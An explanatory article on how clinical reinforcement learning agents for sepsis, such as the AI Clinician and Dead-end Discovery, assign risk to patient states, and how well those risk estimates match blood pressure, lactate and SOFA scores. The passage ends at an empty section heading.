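# Checking whether a learned clinical policy's risk states match medical knowledge

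## The clinical markers and the learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which decisions lead to good outcomes over a series of steps. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 papers from 2010 to 2019 that applied it to intensive care, most of them about drug dosing. An agent trained on intensive care records learns to assign a number to every condition a patient can be in, and a low number is a prediction that the patient will die.

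Doctors know many of the signs that a patient may die of sepsis, the illness that many of these agents address. These signs include low blood pressure, raised lactate and failing organs. An obvious way to test a trained agent is to check whether the patients it rates as endangered are the ones a doctor would worry about. This is harder than it sounds, partly because the clinical measurements are imperfect too, and partly because "the agent has learned about blood pressure" can mean several things.

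### Sepsis, blood pressure and lactate

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. It reports roughly 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. Septic shock is the more lethal form, in which the circulation fails.

Identifying sepsis in a database requires a rule that a computer can apply, and the usual one comes from an expert consensus known as Sepsis-3. According to the review *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*, a patient has sepsis when infection causes an acute rise in an organ-failure score called SOFA. Sepsis becomes septic shock when, despite adequate fluids, the patient's blood lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L and they need a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels)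 to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 mmHg or above. MAP is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat.

Organs need a certain pressure to push blood through them. In sepsis the vessels widen and leak, and the pressure drops. Doctors raise it mainly by refilling the vessels with intravenous fluid or tightening them with a vasopressor. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult, and then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. They grade the evidence for the fluid suggestion as low certainty and for the vasopressor suggestion as very low. For patients who are still unstable after the initial fluid, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more. Reinforcement learning researchers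 hoped to fill this gap in knowledge.

There is no single agreed threshold for a low MAP. The Society recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, but for patients aged 65 or older it now suggests a range of 60 to 65. A MAP of 62 is therefore on target for a 70-year-old and below target for a 50-year-old. SOFA assigns a point for any MAP below 70. Anyone checking whether an agent "recognises hypotension" has to choose one of these thresholds first.

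Tissue that gets too little oxygen switches to a form of metabolism that produces lactate, so *Modified cardiovascular SOFA score in sepsis* treats lactate as an essential marker. Levels between 2 and 4 mmol/L are already associated with higher mortality, according to Prescott and colleagues. But *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, a research-priorities review, points out that lactate can rise without any fall in blood pressure because sepsis can disturb the cells' metabolism directly. The review adds that adrenaline-like substances can also raise lactate, including those doctors infuse, so a high reading can be partly an effect of treatment.

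The two markers often give different results. *Hyperoxia toxicity in septic shock patients according to the Sepsis-3 criteria* re-analyzed a trial in septic patients on vasopressors, which are drugs that maintain blood pressure. Of the 397 patients with a lactate reading, 167 (about two in five) had a level of 2 or below, which is not considered elevated. If an agent's risk estimates follow one marker closely, they cannot follow the other equally closely.

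### Organ-failure scores

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) dates from 1996. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 for its worst state over 24 hours, giving a total between 0 and 24. In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and an international group of colleagues published a revision, SOFA-2, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. They developed it from expert panels and data on 3.34 million intensive care admissions in nine countries. The MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* and the review *The SOFA score* list the original thresholds, and the table compares the two versions.

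| Organ system and measure | Original SOFA: 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 points | SOFA-2: 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs: blood oxygen relative to oxygen breathed in (PaO2/FiO2, mmHg) | under 400 / under 300 / under 200 with breathing support / under 100 with support | 300 or less / 225 or less / 150 or less with support / 75 or less with support |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 13–14 / 10–12 / 6–9 / under 6 | 13–14 / 9–12 / 6–8 / 3–5 |
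| Circulation: MAP, then drug dose in μg/kg/min | MAP under 70 / dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine / norepinephrine up to 0.1 / norepinephrine above 0.1 | MAP under 70 / norepinephrine up to 0.2 / above 0.2 to 0.4 / above 0.4 |
| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 / 2.0–5.9 / 6.0–11.9 / above 12 | above 1.2 / above 3 / above 6 / above 12 |
| Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 / 2.0–3.4 / 3.5–4.9 / above 5 | above 1.2 / above 2 / above 3.5 / dialysis, or meeting the criteria for it |
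| Clotting: platelets, thousands per μL | under 150 / under 100 / under 50 / under 20 | 150 or less / 100 or less / 80 or less / 50 or less |

The table leaves out some alternatives, such as low urine output for the kidneys and other drugs for the circulation. In the circulation row, scores above 1 point measure treatment. Under the original SOFA, a patient with a MAP of 75 on norepinephrine at 0.15 μg/kg/min gets 4 points, while an untreated patient with a MAP of 60 gets 1. This is reasonable, because needing the drug is itself a sign of how ill someone is. But it also means that a doctor who starts a vasopressor raises the patient's SOFA score. If an agent recommends vasopressors and takes SOFA as an input, that input therefore partly reflects whether the patient is already on them.

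SOFA-2 reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, and the same treated patient now scores 2. Under the original rules, 2 points for circulation required low-dose dopamine or dobutamine, which few units now use as a first choice, and only 0.9% of patients received that score. Under SOFA-2, 8.9% do. The revision also counts newer kinds of breathing support, such as high-flow nasal oxygen, and mechanical devices that assist the heart. The group considered adding the gut and the immune system but decided against both. In the one database where Ranzani and colleagues compared individual patients, 49% kept the same total, 40% dropped and 11% rose. Any agent built before October 2025 uses the original score, and a total of 10 on one version is not directly equivalent to a 10 on the other.

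SOFA-2 predicts death barely better than the original SOFA, if at all. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranzani and colleagues report 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original, with overlapping uncertainty. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found no difference among 11,892 sepsis patients who received early drugs to raise blood pressure or stimulate the heart (0.731 against 0.732). *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* (Deveci, Boran and colleagues, 2026) found none among 222 patients in one Turkish hospital. Ranzani and colleagues mainly wanted to describe organ dysfunction faithfully, and their rules let that override predictive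 accuracy where the two conflicted.

With an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85, SOFA regularly ranks a survivor as higher risk than a patient who died. An agent that agreed with SOFA perfectly would repeat those mistakes, so when SOFA is used to grade an agent, some of the disagreements might be corrections.

Vasopressor dose also strongly predicts death. Huang and colleagues found mortality of 11% among patients whose peak dose stayed at or below 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent, and 47% among those above 0.5. In the Turkish cohort, 84% of the patients who died had needed a vasopressor, compared with 21% of survivors. After accounting for vasopressor need, Deveci and colleagues detected no additional predictive value from lactate. Sicker patients get more vasopressors, so these associations don't measure the drugs' effect on mortality. This is called confounding by indication,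 and an agent that learns from hospital records has to account for it.

Studies in this area also use two other acuity scores. SAPS II, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, combines the worst readings from the first 24 hours in intensive care with age, type of admission and certain chronic diseases, and converts the total into a probability of dying in hospital. OASIS, the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score, is similar but uses ten items and no laboratory tests. SAPS II, OASIS and SOFA all exclude lactate, so lactate provides a check that the scores do not already cover.

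### The AI Clinician

The best-known agent in this field is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Its design is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it from the published code.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of anonymised intensive care records from about 43,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Ji and colleagues extracted 20,090 admissions that met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Like the original study, they excluded patients who died shortly after doctors had stopped their vasopressors, since those patients may have moved to comfort care. The code divides each stay into four-hour steps, with at most 20 steps around the onset of sepsis. Four hours is a long time in septic shock, where a vasopressor shows its effect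 within about half an hour. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that the interval is coarse and call it a trade-off with the data available.

A *state* is the summary of a patient at one time step on which the agent bases its decision. Here it is built from 47 or 48 variables, including age, blood pressures, laboratory results, ventilator settings, fluid balance and SOFA itself. K-means clustering, a standard algorithm, sorts the time steps from all patients into 750 groups with similar values across all the variables. The agent uses only the group number, so it treats any two patients in group 412 identically, even if their MAP or creatinine differs. Every course ends in one of two further states, death or survival at 90 days.

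An *action* is a treatment choice. The AI Clinician has 25 actions, one for each combination of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Each scale has a zero and four bands of increasing dose. A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, in each state. Counting how often the doctors in the records chose each of the 25 actions in each of the 750 states gives their policy, which researchers call the *behaviour policy*. The agent estimates where patients go next by counting how often patients in the records moved from a given state, on a given treatment, to each other state. The method assumes that the next step depends only on the current state and treatment.

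The agent tries to maximise its *reward*, which is plus 100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and minus 100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Some critics wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve a short-term reading can worsen long-term survival. They added that experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good".

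The AI Clinician's reward does not include MAP or SOFA, so if its low-value states turn out to be full of patients with low blood pressure and failing organs, the agent learned this from which patients lived and died. By contrast, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, builds its sepsis reward from a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for vasopressor use. An agent trained on that reward should assign low values to high SOFA scores, so we learn little from finding that pattern. *MedGym* keeps lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a safety measure, so at least one marker can still serve as a test.

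The *value function* is the agent's estimate of future reward. For a state s under a given policy it is

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the patient starts in s ],

where E stands for the average over possible futures, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The companion quantity Q(s, a) is the same estimate given that the patient first receives treatment a. An agent that simply wants the best outcome picks the treatment with the highest Q, and V is then equal to that highest Q.

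With the AI Clinician's reward, and with γ set to 1 for simplicity, a state's value is V = 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, where p is the probability that the patient dies within 90 days. A value of 60 means a 20% risk of death, and a value of −10 means 55%. A *risk state* is one to which the agent assigns a value low enough to imply that the patient is likely to die. The most extreme risk states are those from which no treatment can save the patient, which some researchers call dead-ends.

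A game-playing agent learns by trying moves and observing the results. An agent can't experiment on patients that way, so the AI Clinician learned only from records of past care, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. An agent trained this way may come to favour treatments for which the records contain little evidence, so the AI Clinician's designers limited it to actions that doctors took reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, the figure was 5% or less, so there was little evidence about how well the recommended treatment worked in those states.

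The last term is *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from data produced by other decision-makers. The AI Clinician study used importance sampling, which gives more weight to stays in which doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose the policy always picks one treatment, and a stay has two steps, with doctors choosing that treatment with probability 0.2 at the first and 0.5 at the second. If they chose it both times, the stay gets a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.5 = 10, so that it also represents similar stays in which doctors chose differently. If they disagreed with the policy even once, the weight is zero, or close to zero if the evaluator lets the policy deviate a little. The stays in these data average about 14 steps. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at every step, only about one stay in 16,000 would match throughout,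 so the estimate can depend on very few patients.

Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model of how patients move between states. They simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. That is an impressive match, but it is a match of averages. A model that gave every single patient a 22.5% chance of dying would pass just as well, and it would know nothing about who is in danger. (The designers themselves say the system is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.)

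### Three questions that look like one

When someone says that an agent "takes account of" blood pressure, they could mean that its state includes blood pressure, that its risk estimate changes with blood pressure, or that its recommended treatment does. People often conflate these claims, but showing that one is true doesn't show that the others are.

Consider an invented patient, a woman of 58 with pneumonia. At eight in the morning her MAP is 74 and her lactate 1.4. By noon she has had her 30 mL/kg of fluid, and yet her MAP is 56 and her lactate 4.1. She is not on a vasopressor. Most doctors would say that she is now in much greater danger and that it is time to start one. Three imaginary agents, each choosing between more fluid and a vasopressor, might rate her like this:

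| Agent | MAP and lactate in the state? | Q at 8:00 (fluid / vasopressor) | Q at 12:00 (fluid / vasopressor) | Estimated risk of death | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60 / 54 | −10 / −16 | 20%, then 55% | Fluid both times |
| B | Yes | 60 / 54 | 57 / 58 | 20%, then 21% | Fluid, then vasopressor |
| C | No | 60 / 54 | 0 / 10 | 20%, then 45% | Fluid, then vasopressor |

Agent A estimates a higher risk for the patient but doesn't change its recommendation. Both of its Q values fall by 70 points, so their order stays the same, and only the order determines the recommendation. Agent B switches to the vasopressor, although its estimate of her risk hardly changes. Agent C has neither marker in its state but still behaves as a doctor would expect. It might be relying on a racing heart and falling urine output, which tend to accompany low blood pressure and high lactate. If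 so, it would presumably go wrong on a patient whose heart rate and urine output didn't follow that pattern.

Agents A and B receive MAP as an input, but a change in MAP may not affect their output if they use a design like the AI Clinician's, which clusters patients' states using nearly fifty variables. If the woman's other measurements changed little between eight and noon, she could stay in the same group, and her value and treatment would then stay the same too.

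The table doesn't establish that A or B is faulty, though both may well be. A value estimates the patient's outcome given future treatment, so it doesn't quite measure how ill the patient is now. If norepinephrine reliably rescued patients like this one, 21% could be correct and B would be the best of the three. A goes against the guideline by waiting for more fluid before starting vasopressors, but the evidence on this point is rated very uncertain in the guideline itself. Prescott and colleagues cite a large trial, CLOVERS, that found no difference in 90-day mortality between starting vasopressors early and starting them later. We can't call A wrong without knowing what happened to patients like her under each treatment, which the markers alone cannot show.

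## How an agent assigns risk to a patient's state

With γ set to 1, a value of −10 from the AI Clinician means a 55% risk of death. This conversion works only for some reward designs, and even then it gives the risk under one particular treatment policy. When a value doesn't represent a risk of death, there is no particular reason to expect low-value states to match known predictors of death, such as blood pressure or SOFA.

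### When a value is a probability

Suppose an agent receives a reward of b if the patient survives and d if the patient dies, with nothing in between. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 1, so that late rewards count as much as early ones. If p is the probability of death, the average future reward is V = b(1 − p) + dp, and rearranging gives

p = (b − V) / (b − d).

*Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Frost, Li and Harris, 2024) uses a reward of 1 for death and 0 for survival, so a state's value is the probability of death. It trains the model by temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. At each step, the training target is the model's own prediction for the same patient one step later, except at the last step, where the target is the real outcome.

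Suppose two patients pass through a similar state, after which one dies and the other survives. A model trained directly on final outcomes might learn a 100% risk for the first patient's earlier condition and 0% for the second's. Temporal difference learning assigns both conditions a 50% risk because both led to a similar state. This filters out luck, but also real differences that the state doesn't record. If the first patient had an unrecorded cancer, for example, 50% would be wrong for both patients.

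The model ranked patients well. Frost and colleagues developed it on about 65,000 patients from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases and then tested it on 21,000 in Salzburg. For death within 28 days, its AUROC in Boston was 0.84, against 0.80 for the best model trained directly on outcomes and 0.69 for SOFA. In Salzburg it scored 0.79 and the best directly trained model 0.69. (For death within one day, direct training did slightly better in both places.)

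This model predicts what will happen under the care that doctors actually give, so anyone can compare its predictions with the outcomes. By contrast, an agent that recommends treatments usually estimates the risk if the patient gets the best available treatment from now on. The same patient could have a 40% risk of death under usual care and a 15% risk under the best care. But the records show outcomes only under usual care, so they offer no direct check on the 15% estimate.

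Discounting also makes the converted risk inaccurate. With the AI Clinician's rewards of plus and minus 100 and a γ of 0.99, a patient who is certain to die 20 steps from now has a value of −100 × 0.99²⁰, or about −82, which the formula converts to a risk of 91% instead of 100%. A patient who is certain to survive, with the same number of steps left, has a value of about 82 and gets a risk of 9% instead of 0%. The estimate moves closer to 50% as the number of remaining steps grows, so it reflects length of stay as well as the risk of death.

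Intermediate rewards cause a bigger problem. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls a reward of plus or minus R at the end of the stay a widely used baseline and compares it with rewards that also depend on SOFA or NEWS2 (an early-warning score based on vital signs) during the stay. A value learned from one of these mixed rewards combines the chance of survival with expected changes in the score, and no formula can separate the two afterwards.

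So there is a good case for rewarding only survival when the aim is to test an agent against clinical markers. But *medR* (2026), a study of how to design rewards for clinical agents, warns of "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. This noise in outcomes should largely average out for a state that thousands of patients passed through, but not for a treatment that only a handful of them received there.

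A mortality reward also does not guarantee that values will follow a patient's measurements. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) trained agents to set ventilators and then compared their Q values with how well patients stayed within safe ranges. The correlation was −0.04 when the reward depended only on whether the patient survived. It was 0.37 when the reward included the safe ranges, which is unsurprising because the agent was then learning the quantity used for the comparison. When the researchers added a mortality reward of ±100 to the safe-range reward, the correlation fell to 0.04, presumably because the large final reward outweighed the small ones.

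### Dead-end Discovery

Dead-end Discovery is the most developed attempt to build an agent around risk. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argued that hospital records are too limited to reveal the best treatment for each patient, but may contain enough bad outcomes to reveal which treatments to avoid.

A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die with probability 1, whatever treatments follow. A *rescue state* is one from which the patient is certain to recover if the right treatments follow, though a wrong treatment can take the patient out of it. Most patients are in neither kind of state.

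The system has three neural networks. The first, a state encoder, compresses the patient's history into 64 numbers at each four-hour step. It takes in 44 measurements, including MAP, lactate and SOFA, and the last treatment, which is one of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels. Fatemi and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the next set of measurements, without using survival data.

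The other two networks, D and R, take those 64 numbers and estimate a Q value for each treatment, each under a separate decision process. Death earns −1 in D's process, survival earns +1 in R's, and all other rewards are 0. Neither process uses discounting, which would raise the value of a dead-end above −1 whenever death was not immediate.

Q_D(s, a) is therefore the probability of death with a minus sign in front, if the patient gets treatment a in state s and the best treatment at every later step. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the exact value splits this probability into three parts:

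−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment takes the patient into a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the very next step. M_D covers patients who avoid both and still die later despite the best care. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a treatment is the average, over possible next states, of the immediate reward plus the best value available from there:

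Q_D(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [ r_D + max Q_D(s′, a′) ].

Here T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, r_D is the reward for that move, and the maximum runs over the next treatments a′. Only four kinds of thing can happen next, and the identity comes from adding them up. Take an invented treatment:

| What happens next | Probability | Chance of death from there, with the best care | Contribution to −Q_D |
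|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 (F_D) |
| The patient enters a dead-end | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 (P_D) |
| The patient recovers | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| The patient reaches some other state | 0.35 | 0.20 on average | 0.07 (M_D) |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.37 |

Even if doctors make no mistakes afterwards, 37% of patients given this treatment will die. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the other 63% the "maximum hope" of a positive outcome.

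That 63% is also the limit on how often a policy may choose the treatment. Fatemi and colleagues want any policy to satisfy a condition they call treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy should choose it with probability no higher than 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of such a result should get at most a 20% chance of selection. Nobody can read P_D and F_D off the records directly, but Q_D is something a network can learn, and they prove that a policy is secure if it obeys

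π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s. In the example, security alone would allow 70%, since P_D and F_D add up to 30%. The rule allows 63% because it also counts the 7% who die later.

The rule has two limits. First, Q_D gives only the total risk, so a −Q_D of 0.37 could mean a 37% chance of entering a dead-end, or no chance of entering one and a 37% chance of dying later despite good care. Only a Q_D of exactly −1 for every treatment identifies the patient's current state as a dead-end. Second, in a dead-end, the rule forbids all 25 treatments, including giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor. A policy still has to choose one, so the rule can guide care only before the patient reaches a dead-end.

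Fatemi and colleagues use the R-network to confirm the D-network's results. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the exact Q_R is 1 + Q_D. In the example, 35% of patients recover at once and four-fifths of another 35% recover later, which again gives 63%. The R-network therefore provides a second estimate of the same quantity. Requiring both networks to agree guards against training errors but doesn't add a separate kind of evidence about the patient.

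### From the theorem to hospital records

In theory, a state is a dead-end when its value is −1, but Fatemi and colleagues raise a red flag when the D-network's value is −0.25 or below and the R-network's is 0.75 or below. Their yellow flag uses looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. Read literally, the D-network's red-flag threshold means a 25% chance of death with the best care, not certain death.

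They do prove that some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states. The proof doesn't give its value, which could be very close to −1. In Life-Gate, a small grid game in which they had marked out the dead-ends themselves, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most squares correctly. For patients, they used histograms of the test patients to choose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. They also report flag rates on these same patients, so those rates are probably a little too favorable.

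The flags also depend on which treatment's value the system uses. By the definition, a state's risk is the risk of its best treatment, so the system should use the highest Q. Fatemi and colleagues use the median of the 25 instead, because the highest estimate may belong to a treatment so rare in the records that the estimate is unreliable. That is sensible, but it means a state can be flagged even when some treatments carry little risk. Suppose 13 treatments have a value of −0.30 and the other 12 have −0.05. The median is −0.30 and the state gets a red flag (if the R-network agrees), although the best treatments carry only a 5% risk. To flag an individual treatment, the system uses that treatment's own value.

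Neither network's output is a calibrated probability. Each training batch contained 62 time steps drawn at random plus two extra final steps from patients who died. About one patient in ten died, so if a typical stay has 15 steps, the 62 random steps would include a death less than half the time. The extra deaths help the network learn what dying patients look like, but they also raise its risk estimates. This type of network also has a known tendency to overestimate values, and therefore to underestimate risk, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

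*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) shows how large the first kind of error can be. Its model of intensive care mortality was trained with deaths weighted up to balance survivals. On outside data, the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.174, where lower is better. Giving every patient the average death rate would have scored 0.105. Recalibration lowered the model's score to 0.088. The model already ranked patients usefully before recalibration, so the problem was in its percentages. Fatemi and colleagues report no recalibration, so their −0.25 is best treated as a cut-off on a scale, not as a risk of one in four.

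Approximation also weakens the guarantee. With an imperfect network, the security rule holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that real dead-ends get a value of −1. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that if they get −c instead, the rule limits a treatment's probability to 1 − cλ, where λ is the treatment's chance of leading to a dead-end. If the network gave real dead-ends only −0.25, a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to one could be chosen up to 80% of the time, when the intended limit is 20%. They also acknowledge that overestimating any value can break another condition.

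Finally, the names of the two outcomes are slightly misleading. "Death" is the last record of a patient who died within 48 hours of it, and it includes patients who had asked for treatment to stop or whose doctors had disconnected their life support. "Recovery" is discharge from intensive care. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) estimated that under usual practice 6.2% of the patients it studied died in the unit and 12.9% died after leaving it. An agent that counts discharge as success may give a high value to a patient who is well enough to leave the unit but likely to die later.

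### What the flags caught

Fatemi and colleagues used MIMIC-III records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They kept back 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors for testing. These are the red flags at different times before the last record, counting only patients whose stay was long enough:

| Hours before last record | State flagged: non-survivors | State flagged: survivors | Treatment flagged: non-survivors | Treatment flagged: survivors |
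|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

A flag is strong evidence that a patient is in danger. The system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before the end of their stay, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If all the test patients had stayed at least 24 hours, this would mean about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for patients who lived.

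The absence of a red flag is much less informative than its presence. Four hours before the last record, 78% of non-survivors were not in a red-flagged state. Some of them had a yellow flag, and some may have died suddenly, but an agent with this threshold misses most of the patients who are about to die. However, 89.3% of non-survivors had no flag in their first eight hours, which suggests that the system wasn't just flagging patients who were beyond help when they arrived. Blood pressure, SOFA and other measurements also worsened around the time of the first flag.

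It is hard to tell from patients' outcomes whether the flagged states include real dead-ends. No patient survives from a dead-end, so the few flagged patients in the table who survived were not in one. A flagged patient's death proves very little, because the definition covers every possible course of treatment and each patient received only one. Fatemi and colleagues say in their abstract that dead-ends exist in real clinical data, but their warning that a red flag should not be interpreted as a mathematical dead-end is a better guide to what the flags mean.

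The same problem affects the flagged treatments. In a very sick patient, all 25 treatments can fall below the threshold, so a flag on the one the doctor chose doesn't show that it did harm. Fatemi and colleagues found that the treatments given had noticeably worse values than the best five available, but those better values are the network's estimates of what would have happened, and the records can't confirm them. Microsoft notes that more than 200,000 people die of sepsis in US hospitals each year and suggests that any reduction could save possibly tens of thousands. The method could achieve that only if the flagged treatments were causing deaths and another available treatment would prevent them, and this study doesn't establish either condition.

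### Looking at the worst outcomes

A Q value is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replace each Q value with an estimate of the whole distribution of possible returns, where a return is the total reward from one possible future. They then judge each treatment by its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst returns. The parameter α sets the fraction of returns to include. To compute CVaR with α = 0.35, they draw 1,000 returns from the network's estimated distribution, keep the 350 lowest and take their mean.

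The average of the worst outcomes can't be higher than the average of all outcomes, so

−CVaR ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D.

A policy that keeps each treatment's probability below 1 + CVaR therefore still satisfies the security condition, and is more cautious than the original rule requires. A smaller α makes it even more cautious. The R-network is handled the same way, and the median over the 25 treatments still determines whether a state is flagged.

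The invented treatment from earlier had a 37% risk of death. With α = 0.5, the CVaR averages the worst half of its futures. Deaths make up 37 of every 50 of these, so the CVaR is −0.74 and a policy may choose the treatment at most 26% of the time. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists entirely of deaths, so the CVaR is −1 and the rule forbids the treatment altogether, as it would for a dead-end.

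When the only reward is −1 for death, every possible future is worth either −1 or 0, so the probability of death, p, determines the entire distribution. The exact CVaR is −p/α, or −1 once p reaches α. It contains no information that the average lacks, and when α is 0.1 it cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 90% risk. If both methods estimated p perfectly, the new one could not rank patients any better than the old one and would only raise the alarm sooner. Killian and colleagues' usual thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, with α = 0.1, correspond to a 5% risk of death, while the −0.15 and 0.85 they used for the original method correspond to 15%.

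Real networks don't estimate p perfectly, and with imperfect estimates the new version did considerably better than the original. Killian and colleagues tested both on 6,188 patients with sepsis from the newer MIMIC-IV database, 836 of whom died. They used hourly steps and 42 measurements, including MAP and lactate but not the SOFA total. They counted a stay as flagged if the system raised a flag at any point during it. Across all thresholds, the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC) was 0.79 for the new version and 0.66 for the original.

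The new version also adds conservative Q-learning, a training penalty that holds down the values of treatments with little support in the records. Adding only this penalty to the original method raised its AUC from 0.66 to 0.77, and modelling the distribution without the penalty also gave 0.77. Either change alone produces most of the gain, which fits the idea that the original network was poorly trained and that modelling the distribution helped it learn without adding new information about the patients. The penalty needs careful tuning, because the new version did worse than the original at every α when the penalty's weight rose above 0.2.

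The result may also be less stable than it appears. The new version's AUC was 0.79 with all the training data, but 0.70 with three-quarters of it and 0.71 with only a quarter. It beat the original in every case, but such a large gain from the last quarter of the data is strange. The settings may have suited the full dataset particularly well.

Killian and colleagues report that their system warns of danger 10 hours earlier on average. Much of that lead comes from warning about more patients. The first three columns below give their results on the test patients at the thresholds above, and the last column is calculated from the number of patients in each group.

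| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New, α = 1 (plain average) | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

About 13.5% of the patients died, so at α = 0.1 a flag raises the estimated risk only from 13.5% to 17%. Seven in ten survivors are also flagged at this setting, and nurses would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The results at α = 1 are more encouraging, since this setting catches many more of the deaths than the original and its flags are almost as reliable. Killian and colleagues present α as a setting that clinicians can adjust to suit their unit and acknowledge the trade-off, but the earlier warnings and the low false-alarm rates come from different settings.

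The original method's 11% also looks much worse than the rates of under 1% that Fatemi and colleagues reported for survivors. This is partly because the new study used the looser yellow thresholds and counted a flag at any time in the stay, while the earlier figures are for red flags at a single moment. The two studies also had different patients. A false-positive rate for one of these systems is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the period it covers.

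### Work since 2023

*Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) develops part of this approach for choosing treatments by criteria such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Such methods usually learn for a single criterion. The framework instead starts from the full distribution of outcomes under each treatment, so researchers can compare several criteria. This should help most where outcomes come in degrees, such as months of survival or remaining kidney function, because the average alone then doesn't determine the distribution.

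*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates full distributions for healthcare decisions, and penalizes large differences between the distributions for clinically similar people. This could make risk estimates less erratic, but it would also make it harder for an agent to discover that two patients with similar values on the usual markers face different risks.

Outside medicine, *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) learns, without failure labels, which outcomes are irreversible. Its model estimates the fewest steps between two states that the recorded transitions allow, up to a fixed maximum. If no recorded transition leads out of a set of states, the goal is unreachable from there and the estimate goes to the maximum. In hospital records, this approach would classify a condition as escapable if the records connected it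 to recovery even once, however unlikely that recovery was, and as hopeless if nobody had recovered from it, even if no doctor had tried the treatment that would have worked.

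## Whether the learned state contains organ-failure scores

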